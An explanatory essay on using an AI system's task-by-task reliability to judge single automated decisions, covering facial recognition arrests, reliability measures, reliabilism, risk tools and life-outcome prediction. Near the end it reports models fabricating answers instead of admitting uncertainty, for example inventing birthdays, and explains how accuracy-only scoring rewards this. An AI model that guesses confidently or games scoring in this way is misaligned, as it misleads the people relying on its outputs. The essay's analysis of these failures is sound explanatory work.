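# How an AI system's reliability across tasks helps in judging a single automated decision

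## Judging one decision by how reliable the system is at the task

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions about individual people, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, what a scan shows, or whose face a camera caught. An automated decision is one that an AI system makes about a case, or that a person makes largely on the system's output. The people who receive such decisions, and often the officials who sign them, usually cannot tell from the output alone whether it is right. They can ask how often the system is right at that kind of work, and use the answer to judge how much to trust this output. Philosophers and engineers have both studied versions of this inference, which is useful but easy to get wrong.

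A police search in Florida shows the difficulty. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and an officer photographed the surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. A sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran images of the suspect through a facial recognition program and reported "a 93% match" to Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon the following August, but prosecutors later dropped the charges. These details are one side's account, taken from the complaint Dillon's lawyers filed, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (ACLU of Florida, 2026). *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) quotes a reply from the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the program, that its training presents the tool only as an aid to investigation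 and that results are "never 'matches'".

The 93% was a similarity score, not the chance that both pictures showed the same person. A program of this kind turns each face into a mathematical template and scores how close two templates are. The database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and a search returns the most similar faces even if the culprit's is not among them. In that case every candidate is wrong, but the closest lookalike can still score high. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes a second such case at the same sheriff's office. The software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, but time cards showed that Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, was at work at the time.

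Neither number was a sign that its result was wrong. It would have helped to know how often the top candidate was the right person in past searches with pictures this poor. Dillon's lawyers allege that the office running the program does not audit its accuracy, so perhaps nobody had that figure.

### From the process to the output

Such a figure would support an inference about a single output. A task is a kind of work with a recognisable input, output and standard of correctness, such as reading dates from a scanned letter. If a process gives a correct output in, say, 95 of 100 cases of a task, and nothing known about the present case sets it apart from those hundred, then its output deserves about 95% confidence until further evidence comes in.

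Each step in judging a decision by the system's reliability can fail. People ask how reliable the system is in general when they need to know how reliably it picks a face from a blurred still. The 95% accuracy rate may come from easier cases, or the present case may be unusual. Even if the rate applies, 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, and they look just like the correct ones. The rate can therefore tell people how confident to be in a decision, but it can't verify that the decision is correct.

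The judgment depends heavily on the reference class, the group of past cases whose record is used to judge the present one. Searches with passport-quality portraits and searches with photographs of a screen are different reference classes, and the record for portraits would have made the search that named Dillon look more reliable than it was. The judgment also depends on the base rate, which is how common a condition or outcome is among the cases the system sees. If 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, a system that always answers "no tumour" is right 99% of the time but misses every tumour.

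In an invented case used for simpler examples, an agency refuses an applicant a disability allowance. An AI system read the scanned letter from the applicant's doctor and drafted the decision, and a caseworker signed it. All figures below about the agency and its letters are also invented.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct output on a task across different cases, repeated runs and small changes of wording. For example, a system that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan" (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Four measures each capture part of reliability.

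| Measure | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of cases in which the output is correct | The system gets the date right on 900 of 1,000 letters: 90% |
| Consistency | Whether the same case gets the same result when the system runs again | In five runs on one letter it gives 3 March three times and 8 March twice |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the actual share correct | Of 200 dates given at 80% confidence, 160 are right |
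| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on correct outputs than on wrong ones | Among nine right dates and one wrong one, the wrong one has lower confidence than eight of the nine: 8/9, or about 0.89 |

The figure in the last row is an AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination. If every correct output is paired with every wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct output has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

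A good score on one of these measures does not guarantee a good score on the others. A system that misreads the date on a letter as 8 March on every run is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a case as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so a system that fails every time gets the same full score as one that succeeds every time, while one that succeeds three times in five gets 0.04. Calibration can also mislead. A system that attaches 70% confidence to every output and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the wrong ones.

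A system is capable of a task if it can do it at least once, and reliable if it does it dependably. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of attempts at a given case, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%, while the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. An impressive demonstration is evidence of capability, but the applicant for the allowance gets only one attempt, which in this example has an 80% chance of success.

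A system that is always right is also consistent, so nobody needs to measure its reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but think the argument has little practical force for systems that are sometimes wrong, however capable they are. In their tests of 15 models, 24 months of releases brought only small gains in reliability.

### Two systems that fail equally often

They also argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ in a way that matters a great deal to users, since one may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other on a different set each run. Suppose the invented agency receives 1,000 letters, 900 typed and 100 handwritten, and can choose between two systems that each misread 100. System A misreads all the handwritten letters and no others, while System B's mistakes can fall on any letter.

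With A, the agency can send the 100 handwritten letters to a clerk and leave the rest to the system. This removes all of the system's errors. With B, a clerk who rereads 100 letters picked at random will catch about 10 of the errors and miss about 90. To catch them all, the clerk must reread all 1,000 letters, so the system saves no work.

The applicant has even more reason to care which system the agency bought. System A reads every typed letter correctly and no handwritten letter correctly, so 90% is the wrong degree of confidence for every applicant. If the agency bought system B, 90% is the best estimate anyone can make of the chance that a particular letter was read correctly.

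Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. A's advantage also depends on someone having discovered that handwriting causes its errors, and on being able to tell whether a letter is handwritten before relying on the output. Running B a second time doubles the work but will expose some of its errors if they fall on different letters each time. It won't expose errors that fall on the same scattered letters every time.

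An agency or an applicant therefore needs a reliability profile, which shows how reliable a system is on each task instead of giving one average. A profile is jagged when the tasks the system does well or badly don't match the ones people find easy or hard. System A's profile is hardly jagged. It fails on bad handwriting, which people also struggle to read, so a sensible caseworker might have guessed where to look for errors. If A had failed on typed letters with two columns, which people read easily, the caseworker would have guessed wrong.

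### Where the idea comes from

Philosophy has an older version of this idea, now known as process reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Perception, memory and good reasoning tend to produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and hunches tend to produce false ones. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because beliefs based on brief, distant looks are wrong more often. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false.

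Two more of Goldman's points apply directly to automated decisions. First, only a type of process can have a statistic such as producing truth 80% of the time, and a single episode falls under many types. A type described so narrowly that it has only one instance is either wholly reliable or wholly unreliable. Goldman had no precise rule for how broadly to describe a type, which is the same problem as choosing a reference class in statistics. Second, reasoning can only be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truth if its inputs are true. A system that drafts sound decisions from correct dates will still draft bad decisions if it misreads the dates.

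The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations linked to the one in question. An agency's published accuracy measures global reliability, but an applicant would want to know how reliable the system is in situations linked to their own case.

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations, calling it computational reliabilism, and in *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extended it to algorithms generally. Durán contrasts it with transparency, which justifies an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings led to it. On Durán's account, a person may believe an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. The evidence of reliability lies outside the algorithm's workings, in its technical performance, the scientific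 practice around it, and the scrutiny it receives from communities of experts and users. The account therefore suits someone who has no access to the workings. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, and treats a track record as evidence of that tendency.

Durán also warns against being too impressed by a high score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a neural network that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminal and non-criminal, with an AUROC of 0.954. (Durán describes this as about 95% of faces correctly classified, but AUROC measures how well the network ranks the photographs, not the share it classifies correctly.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán objects that facial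 traits alone cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, however well the network sorts. The objection seems right, and it applies well beyond this case. Wu and Zhang presented the network's record of telling two sets of photographs apart as a record of detecting criminals.

Software rarely produces a signed refusal alone, so Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the theory to the person and the system together. A patient, or anyone else the output affects, may accept it as adequate for a task if the joint process is reliable for that task. For the invented applicant, the relevant record is that of the system together with a caseworker who may or may not read the letter. Ferrario and colleagues treat this reliability as a matter of degree. They also note that measuring past performance requires known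 right answers, and nobody has one for the current case when the decision is made.

Engineers came to the question from accidents. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills operators made the opposite choice and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review from 2004, use both cases to argue for appropriate reliance, in which people's trust matches what the automation can do. Over-reliance, in the terms of automated decisions, is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Lee and See also wanted trust to have what they call functional specificity: it should follow the capabilities of each function, and not those of the system as a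 whole. That is close to asking for a reliability profile. (They use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities, a different thing from the calibration of a system's stated confidence.)

The word "jagged" came last, and a contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, in ADS-L's *Phrase*, traces it to a 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick. Based on an experiment with consultants, the paper described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and seemingly similar tasks that it can't do. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express quotes the post, in which Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". The newspaper's own example dates from late 2025,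 a few months after AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, told several leading chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they recommended walking.

Particular failures of this sort often disappear with the next model, but the difficulty they illustrate lasts longer. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it by contrast with people, in whom one skill can often predict ability at similar skills. A clerk who reads dates well in typed letters can probably read them in a typed table, and few employers would test this. An AI system that reads dates well in letters still needs a separate record of how reliably it reads them in tables.

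## Working out which tasks the AI performed

A refusal letter rarely lists the tasks the AI performed. The applicant for the disability allowance learns that the agency refused the claim, and perhaps that it used AI. Because a reliability profile lists tasks, anyone looking for a record relevant to the case first has to work out what the system did between the arrival of the doctor's letter and the refusal.

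The answers to four questions usually show which tasks the AI performed: what went into the system, what came out, what a rule or a person added, and what people took the output to mean. The table gives the answers for the invented allowance and for a judge who uses a risk assessment tool when deciding on bail.

| Question | Disability allowance (invented) | Bail decision |
|---|---|---|
| What went in? | A scan of the doctor's letter | Recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history |
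| What did the system produce? | A reading of the letter, a label (criterion met or not met) and a draft refusal | A forecast: the chance of re-arrest or of missing a court date |
| What did a rule or a person add? | A rule that an unmet criterion means refusal, and a caseworker's signature | A threshold for "high risk", and the judge's decision |
| What did people take the output to mean? | The applicant isn't disabled enough to qualify | The defendant is dangerous or won't turn up |

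The inputs limit what the system could have known. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, point out that a tool has only the recorded facts, while a judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo. (Judges also respond to things that tell them little, such as a defendant's demeanour.)

The output may be a reading, a label, a forecast, a text or an action, such as stopping a payment. One system often produces several of these in sequence. An output, or part of one, is a separate task if it has its own standard of correctness. For example, a draft refusal can describe the medical evidence accurately but give the wrong deadline for an appeal. Some systems go from scan to refusal in a single step. The agency can still test the reading by having the system produce it separately, though the system may not use the same reading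 when it makes a decision.

It is easy to overlook what people and rules contribute to a decision. When a tool forecasts a 35% chance of re-arrest, somebody still has to choose whether 35% counts as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that choice normative rather than empirical. A defendant can accept the forecast but dispute the threshold, and the tool's accuracy record won't settle that dispute.

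The last question matters in Robert Dillon's case, where the face search may have done its task correctly and the error came from how people interpreted its score.

### Reliability along the chain

Suppose the agency's system reads 98% of typed letters correctly and 88% of handwritten ones. Given an accurate reading, it is right 90% of the time about whether the condition meets the legal criterion. (These figures are invented, and the system is neither of the two compared earlier.) If both steps must be right, and errors at one step are independent of errors at the other, the chance that the whole chain is right is the product of the two rates:

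- typed letters: 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, or about 88%
- handwritten letters: 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, or about 79%

Both figures are lower than the reliability of either step. The split also shows where to look for an error:

| Per 1,000 letters (invented) | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| System misreads the letter | 20 | 120 |
| System reads it correctly but misjudges the criterion | 98 | 88 |
| Both steps right | 882 | 792 |

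If an applicant's doctor typed the letter, any mistake is more likely to be in how the system applied the criterion, so that is the first thing to check. If the doctor wrote by hand, the system is more likely to have misread the letter, which anyone with a copy can check in minutes. The share of correct decisions may be slightly higher than the figure in the bottom row, because a misread date sometimes makes no difference and two errors can cancel out.

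However, errors are often linked. A rushed doctor may write illegibly and also describe the condition vaguely, so that the system misreads the same letters it would misjudge anyway. Fewer letters then contain an error. In the extreme case, all 100 misjudged letters in 1,000 handwritten ones are among the 120 misread ones, and 88% of the letters have no error. If no letter is both misread and misjudged, 78% have no error. For typed letters the range is only 88% to 90%, so it hardly matters whether the errors are independent.

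Linked errors can make a check useless, even though they make a chain of tasks slightly more reliable. Suppose the agency adds a second system to review the judgement about the criterion, and it is also wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong on 1 letter in 100. If both get the same letters wrong, that rises to 10 in 100, and the second system catches none of the first one's errors.

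Real systems can share errors even when their designs differ. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model that used government registers missed 36% of those who had one. If five models each missed 36% independently, all five would miss the same person in only about 0.6% of cases, but the top five all missed the same 21%. A caseworker who reads the system's summary instead of the letter can also share its errors.

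### Perceiving, judging and predicting

The 98% and the 90% in the example are for different kinds of task. In the 2019 talk *How to recognize AI snake oil*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sorted uses of AI into three groups. The first, perception, includes turning speech into text and telling whether two photographs show the same face. Narayanan argued that AI had improved quickly at these tasks because they have correct answers and a system can learn the pattern from enough data. The second, automating judgement, includes filtering spam, grading essays and spotting hate speech. People supply the examples for these tasks, and reasonable people disagree about some of them. Narayanan thought AI could improve at these tasks but would never be perfect. The third, predicting social outcomes, includes predicting who will reoffend or do well in a job. Narayanan called these uses "fundamentally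 dubious" because nobody can see the future.

Reading the doctor's letter is perception, and anyone can compare the output with the page. Deciding whether the condition meets the criterion is judgement, so the 90% depends on whose answers count as correct. If senior caseworkers supplied those answers, the 90% measures how often the system agrees with them, not whether they apply the law too strictly, as an applicant might complain.

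Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, add the case in which software applies a rule that people wrote. They illustrate the differences with college admissions. A college could apply a rule, admitting everyone above a fixed test score who has at least one extracurricular activity. It could automate judgement by training a model on admissions officers' past choices. Or it could use prediction, training a model to forecast each applicant's first-year grades. All three produce an admission or a rejection, but showing an error would require the text of the rule in the first case, the opinion of competent officers in the second, and grades that do not exist yet in the third.

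Seven years later, Narayanan's typology works better for tasks than for products. A single language model can now read the letter, judge the criterion and draft the refusal, so knowing which type of AI the agency bought doesn't show which tasks it performed. Narayanan's list did not include drafting text. His later book with Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil*, separates generative AI, whose progress they call genuine, from predictive AI. More recently, Fortune reported that Narayanan aims the "snake oil" charge at systems said to make high-stakes predictions about people, and largely not at generative AI.

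Whether a system is perceiving, judging or predicting also depends on the answers it learned from. Given the same scan, a system trained on biopsy results may perceive whether there is a tumour, one trained on radiologists' opinions may judge whether the scan looks suspicious, and one trained on later patient records may predict whether the patient will develop cancer.

Belonging to the perception group does not guarantee a reliable result either. Narayanan expected face recognition to keep getting more accurate, but even a more accurate search cannot find a culprit whose face is not in the database. The typology is therefore a better guide to what would count as an error, and who could spot one, than to how often errors happen. The third group, predicting social outcomes, may be an exception. Narayanan claimed that AI predicts these outcomes not substantially better than manual scoring with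 a few facts, and researchers have since tested that claim at length.

### How well AI predicts people's lives

Narayanan's main evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, which *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the following year. A long-running study had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, with surveys at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave 160 teams the data up to age 9 and some of the results at age 15, and asked them to predict six outcomes for the remaining families. These included the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff.

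The teams had 12,942 facts, or features, about each family and 2,121 families to learn from. The organisers scored predictions by R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. Narayanan thought most people would expect something between 0.5 and 0.8. The best score for grades was 0.19. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error at that score is still √0.81, or 90%, of what it would be from guessing the average. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple benchmark that used four features. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the team's technique.

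In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families to learn why outcomes were hard to predict, with an emphasis on children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The model predicted that a boy they call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. A girl they call Bella lost her father after the last survey the model could use, and her mother became depressed.

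From the interviews they built an account of prediction error with two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. Charles's record may have looked just like that of a child who studied upstairs. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record. Adding more families to the data would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more facts about each family would reduce irreducible error but make learning harder, because the number of possible records grows exponentially. Even if all 12,942 features were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

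Lundberg and colleagues expected better predictions over very short periods, or where a person's past value is a good guide to the future one. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) found examples of the second case in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. But R² was 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's height. Even for height, a model with only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did as well as the chosen model. Across all outcomes, the median gain in R² over a single-feature model was 0.01.

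The claim that AI can't predict life outcomes is too broad, and Cantrell and colleagues' results do not automatically apply to an agency's system. Their forecasts were for six years ahead, while social services often forecast weeks or months ahead. Agencies usually have records on more people but know less about each. They also have to predict a later period than the one their models were trained on, which makes prediction harder.

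The Dutch competition gave researchers much more data. One group of teams had registers covering about 4 million people, and another had a survey of fewer than 1,000 people whose outcomes were known. The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it flagged had one. The best survey model found 66%, and 91% of those it flagged had a child. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines these two shares, was 0.59 for the registers and 0.76 for the survey. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its F1, but the registers still did no better after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only that answer had an F1 of 0.64.

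Sivak and colleagues also simulated how much chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception would limit a model that knew everyone's age, partnership and intentions. Under their assumptions, the highest possible score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, so predictions could improve on 0.76 but could not be perfect.

Better AI might make some of that improvement. In the competition, a language model adapted to people's life histories scored 0.57 on the registers, just behind a conventional method, but the entries date from 2024. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* bases the finding in its title on essays by people born in Britain in 1958. *LifeSentence* (2026) found that a language model adapted to life histories could compete with other methods while learning from fewer people, but those methods' forecasts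 were weak, so competing with them does not show that the model forecasts well.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable. They argue that a limit holds only for the information and methods at hand, and that nobody can tell how much of today's error is pure chance. This is right about science, but it matters less to somebody contesting a decision, because the agency decided with the data it had and could not use a forecast that more data might one day support.

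### Whether a modest forecast is worth using

Wang and colleagues think low accuracy is only one of the problems with "predictive optimization", their term for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They examined eight such systems, for purposes ranging from bail to life insurance, and found evidence of seven recurring flaws in each, though some of that evidence was partial or circumstantial.

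Even good forecasts would not tell an institution what to do. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of poor marks and the other because they plan to move to another city, and tutoring will help only the first. A decision can also change the predicted outcome, as when higher bail makes reoffending more likely. Past decisions distort the data too. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, because hospitals had more often put them in intensive care.

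Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid the flaws. They require less of developers when little is at stake, such as when a travel agency guesses who might want a holiday, and more when the decision imposes a burden such as detention and the person has no alternative.

One reply is that someone has to decide anyway, and people forecast badly too. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* cites at least seventy years of findings that simple statistical models predict outcomes such as reoffending as accurately as human judgement does. Narayanan grants that simple formulas beat experts in many domains, partly because different people, or the same person on different days, give different answers to the same case. According to Lundberg and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing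 judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no increase in crime.

Results from courtrooms are less encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank defendants by risk better than chance but far from perfectly. They find that comparisons between tools and people give mixed results, and that tools have so far had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk tool's recommendations did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool's score, or with a language model, made the decisions less accurate.

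The reply is also a better argument for formulas than for AI. Narayanan cites a comparison in which COMPAS, a commercial risk tool with 137 features, predicted re-arrest with 65% accuracy, while a formula using only age and the number of prior offences was 67% accurate. If the two are about equally accurate, the formula has the advantage that a defendant can check it by hand.

Sometimes it is better not to choose between individuals at all. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model of aid in which targeting individuals works better than targeting whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though not for decisions such as bail.

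Both sides can be right, because a forecast's usefulness depends on what it is used for. About 15% of people in the Dutch registers had a child in the period, compared with 55% of those the best model predicted would. That could be a large improvement for a city planning nurseries. But 45 of every 100 people the model flagged had no child, so its prediction would be a poor basis for a decision about any one of them.

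### Accurate at the wrong thing

A forecast also has to be about the right thing. Institutions often cannot observe what they care about, so developers train the system on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. The project page for *Against Predictive Optimization* sets the two side by side for each of the eight systems, including these four:

| System | What the decision should turn on | What the system learned to predict |
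|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (bail) | Risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare investigations) | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years |
| ImpactPro (extra care for high-risk patients) | Medical need | Healthcare costs |
| Facebook's suicide tool (welfare checks) | Risk of suicide | Whether someone had assessed the person as high-risk |

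The gap between what a system predicts and what the judge wants to know can be large even when the system predicts its target perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 released defendants commit an offence and police arrest 20 of those 40. A tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly will flag those 20 and miss the other 20 offenders. It is 100% accurate at predicting re-arrest but 80% accurate at predicting offending, which is what the judge wants to know. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the offenders it misses will mostly live elsewhere, and its accuracy on re-arrest will not reveal this. Healthcare costs have a similar defect as a measure of need, because people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people who can get it.

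The last row of the table shows why it helps to identify the target before naming the task. A system that learns which people an assessor considered high-risk is imitating the assessor, even if, like Facebook's tool, it seems to make predictions. A good score would show that the system agrees with assessors, but not whether assessors can tell who is in danger.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) treat this as a question of validity, the social science term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They want agencies to ask it before building a tool, since more data and a better model will only bring the system closer to its existing target.

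The invented agency also relies on a proxy. The legal test is whether the applicant's condition meets the criterion, but the system assesses whether the condition described in the doctor's letter does. The two usually give the same result. But if the doctor wrote three lines and left out that the applicant can't climb stairs, the system can read the letter correctly, apply the criterion as a senior caseworker would, and still wrongly refuse the applicant. A more accurate system would also refuse this applicant, but a fuller letter might change the result.

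## Why AI systems are more reliable at some tasks than others

No system could have made up for a doctor's three-line letter or foreseen that Charles would spend a school term in the basement. But most differences in a system's reliability across tasks come from the text it learned from, whether its developers could check answers during training, misleading features of a case, and the number of steps in a task. Knowing these causes helps a person guess how well a system will do at an untested task, though it doesn't provide a numerical estimate of reliability.

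### Rare inputs and rare answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast collection of text, most of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining. They then train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argued that pretraining still affects how a model does these tasks. The paper predicted that models would be more accurate when a task is common in internet text and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if the task is purely mechanical.

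One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every message, but OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The size of the shift also mattered, because a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. It turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12, and this wrong answer was fluent, with no visible sign of error.

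Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. It correctly counted the letters in a string of 30 but also answered 30 for a string of 29, a number that appears much less often in text than 30.

Those results are now dated. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for the usual first letter. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. A current system that can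 run code could decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python, a kind of remedy McCoy and colleagues suggested.

No short program can read a doctor's handwriting, so the older finding may still be useful there. If the doctor wrote that the applicant can stand for 29 minutes, or named a rare drug, a caseworker should check whether the system read it as "30 minutes" or as a common drug with a similar-looking name. This is a guess by analogy, but it is easy to check.

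Training data also covers a smaller share of possible problems as they get more complex. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and 81 million for four-digit numbers, so a model is much less likely to have seen any particular four-digit problem. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* adds that long multiplication requires storing partial results for later, which standard training teaches badly. The Kempner Institute's *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* reports that Harvard researchers also saw AI systems' performance on number puzzles drop sharply as the puzzles required combining more relationships.

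### Why models guess

Thin coverage in the training data explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it guesses instead of declining to answer. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to pretraining and to the way developers score models afterwards.

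Their argument about pretraining starts from the fact that any language model can double as a test of whether a statement is valid. Suppose there are *E* plausible wrong statements, and count a statement as passing if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Now apply this test to a mixture that is half valid statements and half wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified − (number of valid statements ÷ *E*) − δ

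where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is usually small after pretraining. The proof considers the two ways to misclassify a statement. If a wrong statement passes, the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*. If valid statements fail, a calibrated model still gives failing statements about as much total probability as they deserve. The valid ones are too few to take up much of it at less than 1/*E* each, so most of it goes to wrong statements.

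Birthdays fit the formula well, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and no pattern connects people to dates. For facts like these, a model's share of wrong answers after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

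Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is never worse than leaving a blank. If tests deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, a guess would earn *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and would be worthwhile only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

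*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, published in Nature, 2026) shows that choosing a model by accuracy can favor the one that makes more things up. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it declined to answer when unsure.

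The proof covers pretrained models, and later training and web search can both reduce errors, so it is best used to rank facts by how likely the system is to get them wrong. The result about one-off facts doesn't apply to how well the system reads the doctor's letter, because the system has the letter's text as input. It does apply to anything the draft refusal adds from memory, such as the address of a local appeals office, and a careful applicant would check those details first.

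### Whether training could check the answer

After pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A computer can quickly score millions of attempts at a sum with a known answer or a program with tests to pass. It can't score advice to a friend in the same way, so developers have to rely on ratings from people or another model, which are slower or less trustworthy.

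According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Andrej Karpathy argues that automation depends more on whether someone can verify the result than on whether someone can specify the task. He uses this to explain why the free voice version of ChatGPT was fumbling simple questions while OpenAI's paid coding model could work for an hour and coherently restructure a whole code base. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

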